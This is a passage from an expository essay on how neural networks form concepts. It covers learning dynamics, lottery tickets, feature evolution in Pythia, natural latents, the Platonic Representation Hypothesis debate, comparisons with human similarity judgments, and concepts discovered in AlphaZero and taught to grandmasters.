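Saxe and colleagues also calculate how coherent a category must be for a network to learn it. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and that members of one category always have certain properties that other items have half the time. The category's coherence is the number of members times the number of those properties, divided by √(1,000 × 1,600), or about 1,265. The threshold for learning is 1. The network can learn a category with 40 members and 40 such properties, which has a coherence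 of 1.26, but it doesn't learn one with 30 of each, which has a coherence of 0.71.

### From a distinction to a reusable direction

A distinction that works in only one context is not a concept. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how a distinction becomes reusable during training. Their simplest data set has two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives a direction for shape among red things. Doing the same for blue things gives a second direction. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If α is 1, the same direction represents shape for both colours, as the linear representation hypothesis requires.

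For a two-layer linear network, the score at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ measures how strongly shape and colour interact in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the correct outputs. If either is zero, α is 1. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6.

This affects how far researchers can trust a probe. Suppose they train one to recognise squares using only red shapes. If it would misclassify 2.3 per cent of blue shapes with α = 1, then by Yang and colleagues' approximation it would misclassify 11.5 per cent with α = 0.6.

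The formula for the final score doesn't include the initial weights, although they limit how high α climbs during training. In this model, then, the data determine the final directions, and the network doesn't select a ready-made direction for shape. The exact solution depends on strong simplifications, including symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal for the current features. When Yang and colleagues trained a deep image network on pictures of simple objects, however, α didn't rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. They also found that steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero make directions less consistent, and that removing such steps helped probes generalise in Gemma 4, a Google language model.

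### Winning tickets

The best evidence for selection comes from experiments that delete most of a network. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin used this procedure:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the connections whose trained weights are smallest.
4. Reset the remaining connections to their saved initial weights and train again.

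In "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" (2019), Frankle and Carbin found that they could often delete more than four-fifths of the connections in small image networks without losing accuracy. When they gave the remaining connections new random weights instead of their original starting weights, the network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. They concluded that a large network contains small "winning tickets", whose initial weights happen to suit the task.

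Later work both weakened and strengthened the case. Frankle and other colleagues found that in larger networks they had to reset the weights to their values from shortly after training began, so the winning ticket didn't fully exist beforehand. But in 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues deleted connections from a large image network with random weights, leaving the other weights unchanged. The remaining network matched the accuracy of a smaller, fully trained one on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.

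Training gave Ramanujan's network its abilities by selecting from what was there at the start. But a network with a million connections contains 2 to the power of a million smaller networks, so choosing one can take up to a million bits of information, which only the data can supply. So although the result shows how much selection can achieve, it doesn't show that the untrained network already had concepts for the objects in the photographs.

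### Features during the training of language models

Researchers can now look for selection directly by following individual features through a language model's training. Most of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies at many points over 143,000 training steps.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, compared 32 of these copies with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes in the activations of all the copies together and describes them with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate direction for each copy. If a feature is absent from a copy, training the crosscoder pushes the length of the feature's direction for that copy towards zero, so the lengths show when each feature appears and how strong it becomes. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained probes on the copies and found that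 a probe for a feature made smaller errors in copies where the feature's direction was longer.

The features followed two main patterns. Some existed in the random initial weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Some of these appeared abruptly and others gradually, and most lasted a long time. Before step 1,000, the model mostly learned how often words and pairs of words occur.

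More complex features tended to come later. Features that respond to the previous word or word-piece arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence, and so help the model continue it, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated only moderately with how late the features peaked (r = 0.31).

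Ge and colleagues also connected features to behaviour. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features was enough to disrupt performance, so these features contributed to the model's behaviour.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a similar shift from features for particular words to features for grammatical groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. The shift continued after the model's accuracy stopped improving, so a model can reorganise its concepts without improving its test score.

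If training only chose among fixed directions, a description of the finished model should also fit earlier checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested this on the weights that Pythia uses to turn its last activations into predictions. A sparse autoencoder trained on the final weights failed on early ones, but dictionaries with separate parameters for each checkpoint could follow the same features throughout training. Ge and colleagues likewise found that most features turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost at right angles to their old directions. A feature can therefore keep its identity while its direction changes, so a new direction alone doesn't prove that a concept is new.

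Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, avoid this problem by identifying features by the text they respond to. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of seven points in training and matched features that responded to the same text. In each of two small Pythia models, about 50 features persisted through most of training. Most of these were present by step 1,000, when the smaller model still predicted text badly. About a third were already weakly active before training. A simple classifier could use the way features responded at step 1,000 to tell a future persistent feature from another feature about four times in five.

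The finished models relied on the persistent features. Removing all of them from the smaller model raised its prediction error by 0.90 nats (a unit of information), while removing a similar number of equally broad but less persistent features raised it by 0.57. These two estimates are imprecise and their ranges overlap, but the gap was clear in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats.

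Stecher and colleagues conclude that early training largely selects this set of features and that later training adjusts how the model uses them. When they replaced the features' final directions in the smaller model with those from step 1,000, the error rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features. By step 1,000, the features already responded to much the same text as at the end of training, but their directions at that step weren't useful in the finished model. Some of the increase in error may arise simply because the rest of the model had since adapted to other directions.

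The features that were active before training are weaker evidence for selection than they seem. Random weights turn different words into different activations, so some feature will respond to a given word before the model has learned anything. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers existed before training, and early layers mostly process single words. These features carry information in Shea's sense, but an untrained model makes no good use of it. The features don't yet represent anything by the criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt.

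The language-model evidence therefore suggests that training does both. It selects and strengthens some patterns that random weights happen to contain, but most features form during training, and the more complex ones form late. Pythia models are small by current standards, so the balance between selected and new features may differ in larger models.

### Fodor's own criteria

Even if training creates features, they may not be concepts in Fodor's sense. In 1998, he listed five conditions for any theory of concepts, including that people learn many of their concepts. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned the other conditions into four tests. They left out the learning condition because they saw little controversy over whether modern networks learn concepts.

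Their images belonged to 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either a clean or a fuzzy outline. They tested five image networks, three of which had already learned from large collections of other images. The tests were:

- **Grounding.** If only the shape in an image changes, the network's label should change to match.
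- **Reuse.** A probe for "horizontal" should also work on classes that weren't in its training data.
- **Modularity.** Removing "horizontal" from an activation should leave the shape and outline intact.
- **Causation.** Removing "horizontal" should reduce the network to guessing on labels that depend on it, and leave its other labels unaffected.

The networks succeeded on grounding, reuse and modularity but not on causation. Lovering and Pavlick left the question of causation open because their method removed only one direction for each concept, and a network could have stored the same information elsewhere.

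In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain more exactly what a causal role requires. Researchers propose a simple model of the computation, match its variables to groups of units, and change the units. The network implements the model if its output always changes as the model predicts.

In one of their examples, a network has to judge whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are the same. One unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). The results are equal only when the inputs match, so the two units together play the role of SAME, although neither does alone. If a researcher set only the first unit to zero, the pair would still give the right answer for three of the four possible input pairs. A test that removes only part of a distributed concept can therefore miss its causal role.

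## Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

Two learners can make exactly the same predictions and still think in different terms. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1975 that rival theories can fit every possible observation equally well. For example, Alice might believe that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and that every bias from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. Bob might believe that the same results come from an urn that begins with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and that after each draw someone puts the ball back and adds another with the same mark. After seven heads in ten results, both give the next head a probability of 8/12, and they will agree about every other sequence too. But Bob's model has no fixed bias in it, only a growing collection of balls.

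John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that different learners mostly arrive at the same concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts. First, the physical world allows compact summaries, because most details of one region have no effect far away. Second, many kinds of learner will find the same summaries. Third, these summaries include most everyday human concepts, such as TREE or TEMPERATURE. If he is right, a capable AI system will probably have concepts that people can recognise and use to supervise it.

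### A guarantee of translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that one learner's concepts must sometimes be recoverable from another's. A latent variable is something that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the coin's bias. Suppose that Alice and Bob both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable Λ mediates between them if, for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂:

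P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

It is redundant if anyone can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

Temperature is the standard example. Let X₁ and X₂ be two well-separated regions of gas in a sealed container that has settled into equilibrium. Either region is enough to measure the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Temperature also mediates, because someone who knows it learns practically nothing more about the molecules in one region by studying those in the other. A complete description of X₁ would mediate too, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from X₂.

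If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that Bob uses to explain the connection between the two parts. The proof is short:

1. Alice can calculate her latent from X₁ or from X₂, and the two results always match.
2. Fix the value of Bob's latent. Because his latent mediates, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so Alice's two results are independent as well.
3. Two independent quantities that always match cannot vary, because if they did, they would sometimes differ.
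4. So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's latent has only one possible value.

Bob may never have thought about temperature, but anyone who knew the value of his latent could in principle calculate it.

Only natural latents carry this guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of X₁ as his latent, since someone who knows everything about X₁ can't learn any more from it about X₂. For the guarantee to hold, X₁ alone must therefore determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use a complete description of X₂, so X₂ alone must determine Alice's latent too.

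### Two batches of coin flips

The theorem also covers latents that meet the conditions only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol twice flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median each time. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the median is whichever side came up more often. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly.

The median is nearly redundant, since the two batches have the same median about 98 per cent of the time and disagree mainly when the coin is almost fair. Someone who has seen one batch lacks, on average, only 0.058 bits of information about the other's median (a fair coin flip carries one bit). By the theorem, the information that someone who knows the bias lacks about the median is at most the mediation error (0) plus twice the redundancy error (2 × 0.058), or about 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04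 bits.

The same reasoning applies to the urn. After 1,000 draws, its contents determine all of Bob's predictions about the next 1,000, so they mediate between the batches. They also show which mark has come up more often, which is nearly all the information Carol's median gives her about the future. Bob's model therefore contains this information even though he has no concept of bias.

### What the theorem leaves open

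Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide the world into those parts in the same way. Real learners may do neither. A network trained only on text and one trained only on photographs don't even have the same observations.

Natural latents also don't always exist. If Carol compares two single flips instead of two batches, the flips match only two-thirds of the time, so no varying quantity can be determined with certainty from the first flip alone and also from the second alone. The same coin therefore has a good natural latent when someone divides its history into long batches, but not when they divide it into single flips.

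Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem covers only what someone could calculate from Bob's model. If a concept is a reusable unit of thought, Bob can have all the information and still lack the concept. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect learners to represent natural latents, but they have not proved that learners will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so representing it saves effort for a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so it suits a learner that has to cope with missing inputs.

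Whether learners arrive at the same concepts can depend on the kind of model they build. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) treats a model of the world as a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces observations. A machine that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on needs only two states, and a wasteful version with four can be reduced to it by merging states in pairs. Machines with the same behaviour don't always shrink to a common core like this, and for some simple behaviours they remain far apart in structure even if small errors are allowed. But if the current state, action and observation always fix the next state, there is a unique smallest machine for each behaviour, and under mild conditions machines with nearly the same behaviour have nearly the same core. Cifuentes proves a similar result for machines whose states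 are vectors that change by linear rules. Experiments have found signs of the first of these two kinds of machine in neural networks, but nobody has shown that networks generally contain either kind.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known evidence that networks converge comes from comparing their activations directly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, they approach a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that a larger network is more likely to reach the best one.

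Researchers measure agreement between an image network and a language model by neighbour overlap. They give photographs to the image network and the matching captions to the language model. For each item, they list the k nearest others in each network and find the share that appears on both lists. If k is 3 and the item is a dog, the nearest photographs might show a wolf, a fox and a cat, while the nearest captions describe a cat, a wolf and a vet. The lists share two items out of three, so the dog scores 0.67. The overall score is the average over all items. It depends only on which items are neighbours, so two networks can score 1 even if every distance differs between them.

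Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks. Those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weak networks differed in many ways. They then compared image networks with language models, using photographs and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented as similar belonged to photographs that the image networks also represented as similar.

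The agreement was modest, however. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one such pair of networks, using 1,024 items and ten neighbours. On average, the two lists of ten neighbours shared about 1.4 items, whereas unrelated networks would share about 0.1.

### Correcting for the size of the networks

Larger networks can score as more similar for reasons that have nothing to do with what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some measures give unrelated networks a positive score when their activations are long lists of numbers and the test set is small. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

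Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the photographs, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times to find a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose that a small pair of networks scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the large pair looked more alike only before the correction.

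Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language networks. One of their measures was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, including distant ones. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close together but not on the overall layout, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

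Two replies dispute this conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), by You, Jang and colleagues, argues that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once, how much of the set is compared and whether distances count. To cover the whole set while ignoring distances, they drew the shortest set of links connecting all the items in each network, then counted the links that two networks shared. After calibration, this score also rose with the networks' ability. When they required the links' lengths to match as well, agreement fell sharply and the trend flattened. Under a rule that cuts a link's weight to about 39 per cent when its lengths in the two networks differ by a tenth, the score for the whole set fell to 35 per cent of its original value, and the score for neighbours to 39 per cent. They infer that networks converge on which things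 are related, both nearby and across the whole set, and much less on how far apart they are.

You and colleagues' evidence for agreement across the whole set is weaker than it looks. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of networks they studied, these links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links, so You and colleagues' score mostly repeats what neighbour overlap already measures.

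Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the layers with the highest chance scores set the threshold, and in larger networks it can rise faster than the observed score, as in the example above. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, calibration did not change the trend's sign in any of the four families they tested. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1, far too few to establish a trend, but the reversal shows how much the result can depend on the calibration procedure.

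Shi and colleagues also found that, in the BLOOMZ family, scaling the activations differently reversed the trend for neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92 and the trend for CKA from 0.70 to −1.00, which complicates the case for every side. The trend in neighbour overlap therefore persists after calibration, but not under every reasonable choice of method. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

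### Broad categories and fine detail

In a set of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the set contains just two cars, an image network and a language model will both match one car with the other. In a set of millions, the image network might match a car with one photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with another about the same make.

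Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the set to 15 million items. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means the two networks' lists hardly ever share an item. Pairs of image networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of items, the score for images and text stayed stable as the set grew. Shi and colleagues found much the same on a smaller collection. They attribute the fall at least partly to a change of scale, since the ten nearest items in a larger set are closer together. That explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' reading that the networks share broad categories but organise the detail within them differently.

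Koepke and colleagues gave ImageNet photographs longer, more descriptive captions of up to 500 words, but agreement between image and language networks stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. By one measure, which ranks the similarities of all pairs, this agreement reached only 51 to 58 per cent of that between two image networks. The trend that Huh and colleagues found also levelled off in recent language models when Koepke and colleagues judged ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but it partly continued when they judged ability by how well the models predicted text.

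### Agreement before any learning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that the models were less alike after training than with random weights. The average CKA score between models fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. If networks agree because they have learned about the same world, training should make them more alike.

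All these models have the same basic design and process the same sentences, so even with random weights they can represent the same pairs of sentences as similar. A high score is therefore evidence of shared concepts only if it exceeds the score of untrained networks.

The size of the gap is less certain because the score for trained models varies greatly by layer. Usama and Chang also report an average of 0.944 for the middle layers, so 0.612 may depend on which layers they compared. Their explanation is also hard to apply to photographs and captions, since an image network and a language model share no inputs.

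Agreement among the trained models was high (0.875) in the layers before a probe could predict whether a model would answer correctly, and low (0.274) in later layers. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. Similar activations in two models therefore don't show that the models reason alike, or that either represents the world accurately.

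### From neighbours to concepts

Neighbour overlap compares whole activations, so two networks could have similar neighbours without sharing any particular concept. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) explain how shared concepts could produce the overlap. They assume that each thing has a small number of attributes and that every network represents an attribute as a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis holds. DOG and WOLF share many attributes, so they are neighbours in any good network. But one network may represent FURRY more strongly than another, which changes the distances. This would explain why networks' neighbours match more closely than their overall layouts.

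In support, they trained sparse autoencoders on different networks and found that the features often matched across networks better than the original activations did. A match in features is closer to a match in concepts than neighbour overlap is, but it is still measured by comparing patterns across many items rather than the role of any one feature.

The philosophers Landau and Keren (2026) also argue, in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, that similarity scores can't establish what a network represents without evidence of how it uses its internal states. For example, two networks could respond in the same way to dogs and to horses in bad light, and that wouldn't settle whether either represents DOG. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share structure across images and text, but objects to the wording of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* on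 the grounds that reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

### Choosing the odd one out

The natural abstraction hypothesis also concerns people, and psychologists can compare people with networks by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. The largest collection of these judgments has 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 everyday objects. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. People agree with one another about two-thirds of the time, so no network can be expected to match their choices much more often than that.

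In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the size and design of image networks had essentially no effect on how well they matched people's choices in this task. The training data and objective mattered much more. This counts against the idea that improvement alone brings networks closer to human concepts, at least for images.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) calculated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the activations of VGG-16, an image network, and worked out a small set of dimensions that explained them. They did the same with the human data. The human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, such as whether something is an animal, while the network's mostly concerned appearance, such as shape or texture. Even several network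 dimensions that seemed easy to interpret differed substantially from the human ones on closer comparison.

Language models differ from people in the other direction. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Changde Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million choices about objects from models including ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from words, and Gemini Pro Vision, which could see images. The choices yielded 66 interpretable dimensions, which grouped the objects much as people do. But the models relied more on what an object is, whereas people combine that with how it looks. Both models date from 2023, so newer ones may use appearance better.

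The differences also depend on how broad a distinction is. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new choices from 473 people about sets of three objects. Some sets contained objects from quite different categories, and others contained objects of the same kind. Image networks didn't capture every level at which people organise things, and often missed the broad distinctions. The researchers then trained a model to imitate human choices and used it to adjust other image networks. Afterwards, these networks matched people better at every level and did better on several unrelated tasks. They could therefore represent how people organise things, but ordinary training on images hadn't led them to do so.

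### How much of the agreement comes from human data?

Networks that agree with people may have copied human concepts from their training data. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and can pick the odd one out of "dog", "wolf" and "teapot" from the way people use those words. An image network trained on labelled photographs learns categories that people chose. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement because the structure of the world leads different learners to the same concepts, but training on human data would produce much of the same agreement even if the hypothesis were false.

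Human language does increase the match between models. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a family of image networks trained on photographs and their captions, agreed with language models more than other image networks did. Further training to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories reduced this agreement. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models (which turn text into vectors for comparison) agree more about common words than rare ones. The error seems to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so it would be ten times as large for a word a hundred times as rare. One would expect this if each model estimates a word's meaning from examples in human writing.

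Captions and labels can't fully explain the agreement. DINOv2, the image network that Koepke and colleagues mainly used, learned from photographs without either, and its neighbours still matched those of a language model more often than chance. But people chose what to photograph and posted the pictures on the internet, where the text also came from. Koepke and colleagues say that such overlapping data should lead to agreement about broad categories.

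Nobody has measured what share of the agreement would remain without human influence. To do so, researchers would have to compare people with learners whose data no person had selected or described. Games allow something close to this, because a chess program can learn by playing against itself without seeing any human games.

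## Have machines formed concepts that humans lacked and then learned?

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with the rules and random weights, and became far stronger than any human player. It was trained without human games, so it couldn't have copied its concepts from human play. Researchers have therefore searched it for concepts that chess players already had, and later for concepts they lacked.

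The program combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses the network to explore sequences of moves and picks the most promising move. During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, so its outputs gradually come to reflect what the search finds.

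### Human concepts without human games

Conventional chess programs contain handwritten formulas for many of the ideas that players use, such as material (who has the more valuable pieces), mobility and king safety. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) took such formulas from Stockfish 8 and wrote others, such as one for whether a player still has both bishops. They calculated each concept's value in up to 100,000 positions and trained a linear probe to predict it from AlphaZero's activations. They did this for every layer of the network at many points in training, to find out where and when each concept appears.

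A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't learned the concept, so the researchers also trained probes on the raw description of the board and on the network before training, when its weights were random. These probes usually did badly. For many concepts, probes did badly until about step 32,000 of the network's million training steps, then improved quickly. In the trained network, they typically improved over the first ten of the 20 main layers and then levelled off.

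McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from a handful of human concepts. Before training, none helped. Material and space (how much of the board a player controls) began to help after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to help after 8,000 steps and became much more important from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those players conventionally use.

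Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, found much the same order by studying games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. The version from step 16,000 misjudged exchanges of pieces and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000, which evaluated material well. Later versions improved mainly in judging which attacks on the king would work.

These results support the natural abstraction hypothesis better than most comparisons of image networks and language models do, because nobody chose or described AlphaZero's training data. But they cover only chess, a small world with exact rules, and the probes don't show that the network uses these concepts.

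AlphaZero's choice of chess openings developed differently from that of human players. In the earliest recorded games, White almost always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players tried more openings as the centuries passed. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Separate training runs also ended with different preferences. In one well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that many players now consider equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the other reply nearly as high a probability.

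Human concepts explain AlphaZero's later layers less well. The probes stopped improving there and sometimes did worse. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations into parts without starting from human concepts, and they couldn't explain most of the parts they found in later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers.

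A failed probe is weak evidence that the deeper representations contain concepts nobody could translate, although Lomasov and colleagues call these representations alien. The later layers compute the move, and they may drop information that is no longer needed or store it in a form that a linear probe misses. For example, AlphaZero's early layers carried information about imbalance, as defined in Stockfish. A probe couldn't find this information in the last of the main layers, and imbalance hardly affected AlphaZero's evaluation of positions.

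### Searching for a concept without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, developed a method that, unlike a probe, doesn't need a human concept to start from. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps a learner with a task, and they assume that AlphaZero represents each one as a direction in its activations. The method works as follows:

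1. Take two versions of AlphaZero that differ slightly in strength, and collect positions where they disagree about the best move. Whatever separates them is something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it considered and rejected.
3. Find a direction that separates the chosen line from the rejected ones.
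4. Find other positions where the same direction separates the chosen line from a rejected one. These serve as examples of the concept.
5. Discard the concept if another network cannot learn it from the examples.
6. Discard it if human games seem to contain it already.

In the third step, the researchers look for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every move t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation after move t of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Making it small pushes most entries to zero, which helps remove irrelevant information.

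Suppose the activations have three numbers. After one move, they are (3, 1, 2) for the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) for the rejected line. After two moves, they are (4, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 2). A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as it stands, so suppose also that the chosen line must score at least two points higher after each move. The smallest vector that meets this condition is (1, 0, 0), which gives the chosen and rejected lines scores of 3 and 1 after one move, and 4 and 2 after two. Layer 19 of AlphaZero has 16,384 numbers instead of three, and each pair of lines adds more conditions.

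Some plans prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality, so the chosen line must score lower than the rejected one. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because it may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

### Two filters

Many of the vectors found in this way represent familiar concepts or fit only one position. To test whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose the latest version whose best move matched the finished program's in fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They then trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

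Students learned much more from the examples of a concept than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student played that type of position as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Filtering the candidate concepts by whether a student could learn them removed 97.6 per cent.

The second filter concerns novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions through the network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 23, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The descriptions of the boards themselves had nearly equal ranks, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters.

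In layer 19, AlphaZero's games therefore vary in 412 more directions than human games do, but these aren't necessarily 412 new concepts. Some of the extra directions may come from positions that people rarely reach. Grandmasters may also understand more than their games show.

To judge a single concept, Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild its vector from k directions taken from human games, and then from k directions taken from AlphaZero's games:

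novelty score = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed a further 27.1 per cent, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games represent the concept better than human games do, but human games may still contain it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

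The researchers then tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four of the world's best players, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The study had three phases:

1. The player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's lines of play.
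3. The player tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. They never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, apparently counting those repeated in the second phase twice.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
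| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player. That is consistent with a final score of 7 out of 16 (44 per cent) rather than the 7 out of 15 they print.

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose, so the only difference is that Black's pawn has moved one square.

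That difference becomes decisive a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop in the line that AlphaZero calculated. Players usually value a queen at nine points and a knight and a bishop at six points together, so they would normally avoid this exchange. White then continues developing pieces instead of attacking immediately. But the pawn's advance has weakened the protection around Black's king, and White has the better position. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would have a losing position.

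In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Players normally avoid exposing their king like this, but here the advance opens the board while Black's pieces are badly placed. The grandmaster missed both ideas. He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase, and two of the four new ones in the third.

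### How much did they learn?

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. With four puzzles per concept in each phase, one lucky or unlucky guess changes the score for a concept by 25 percentage points.

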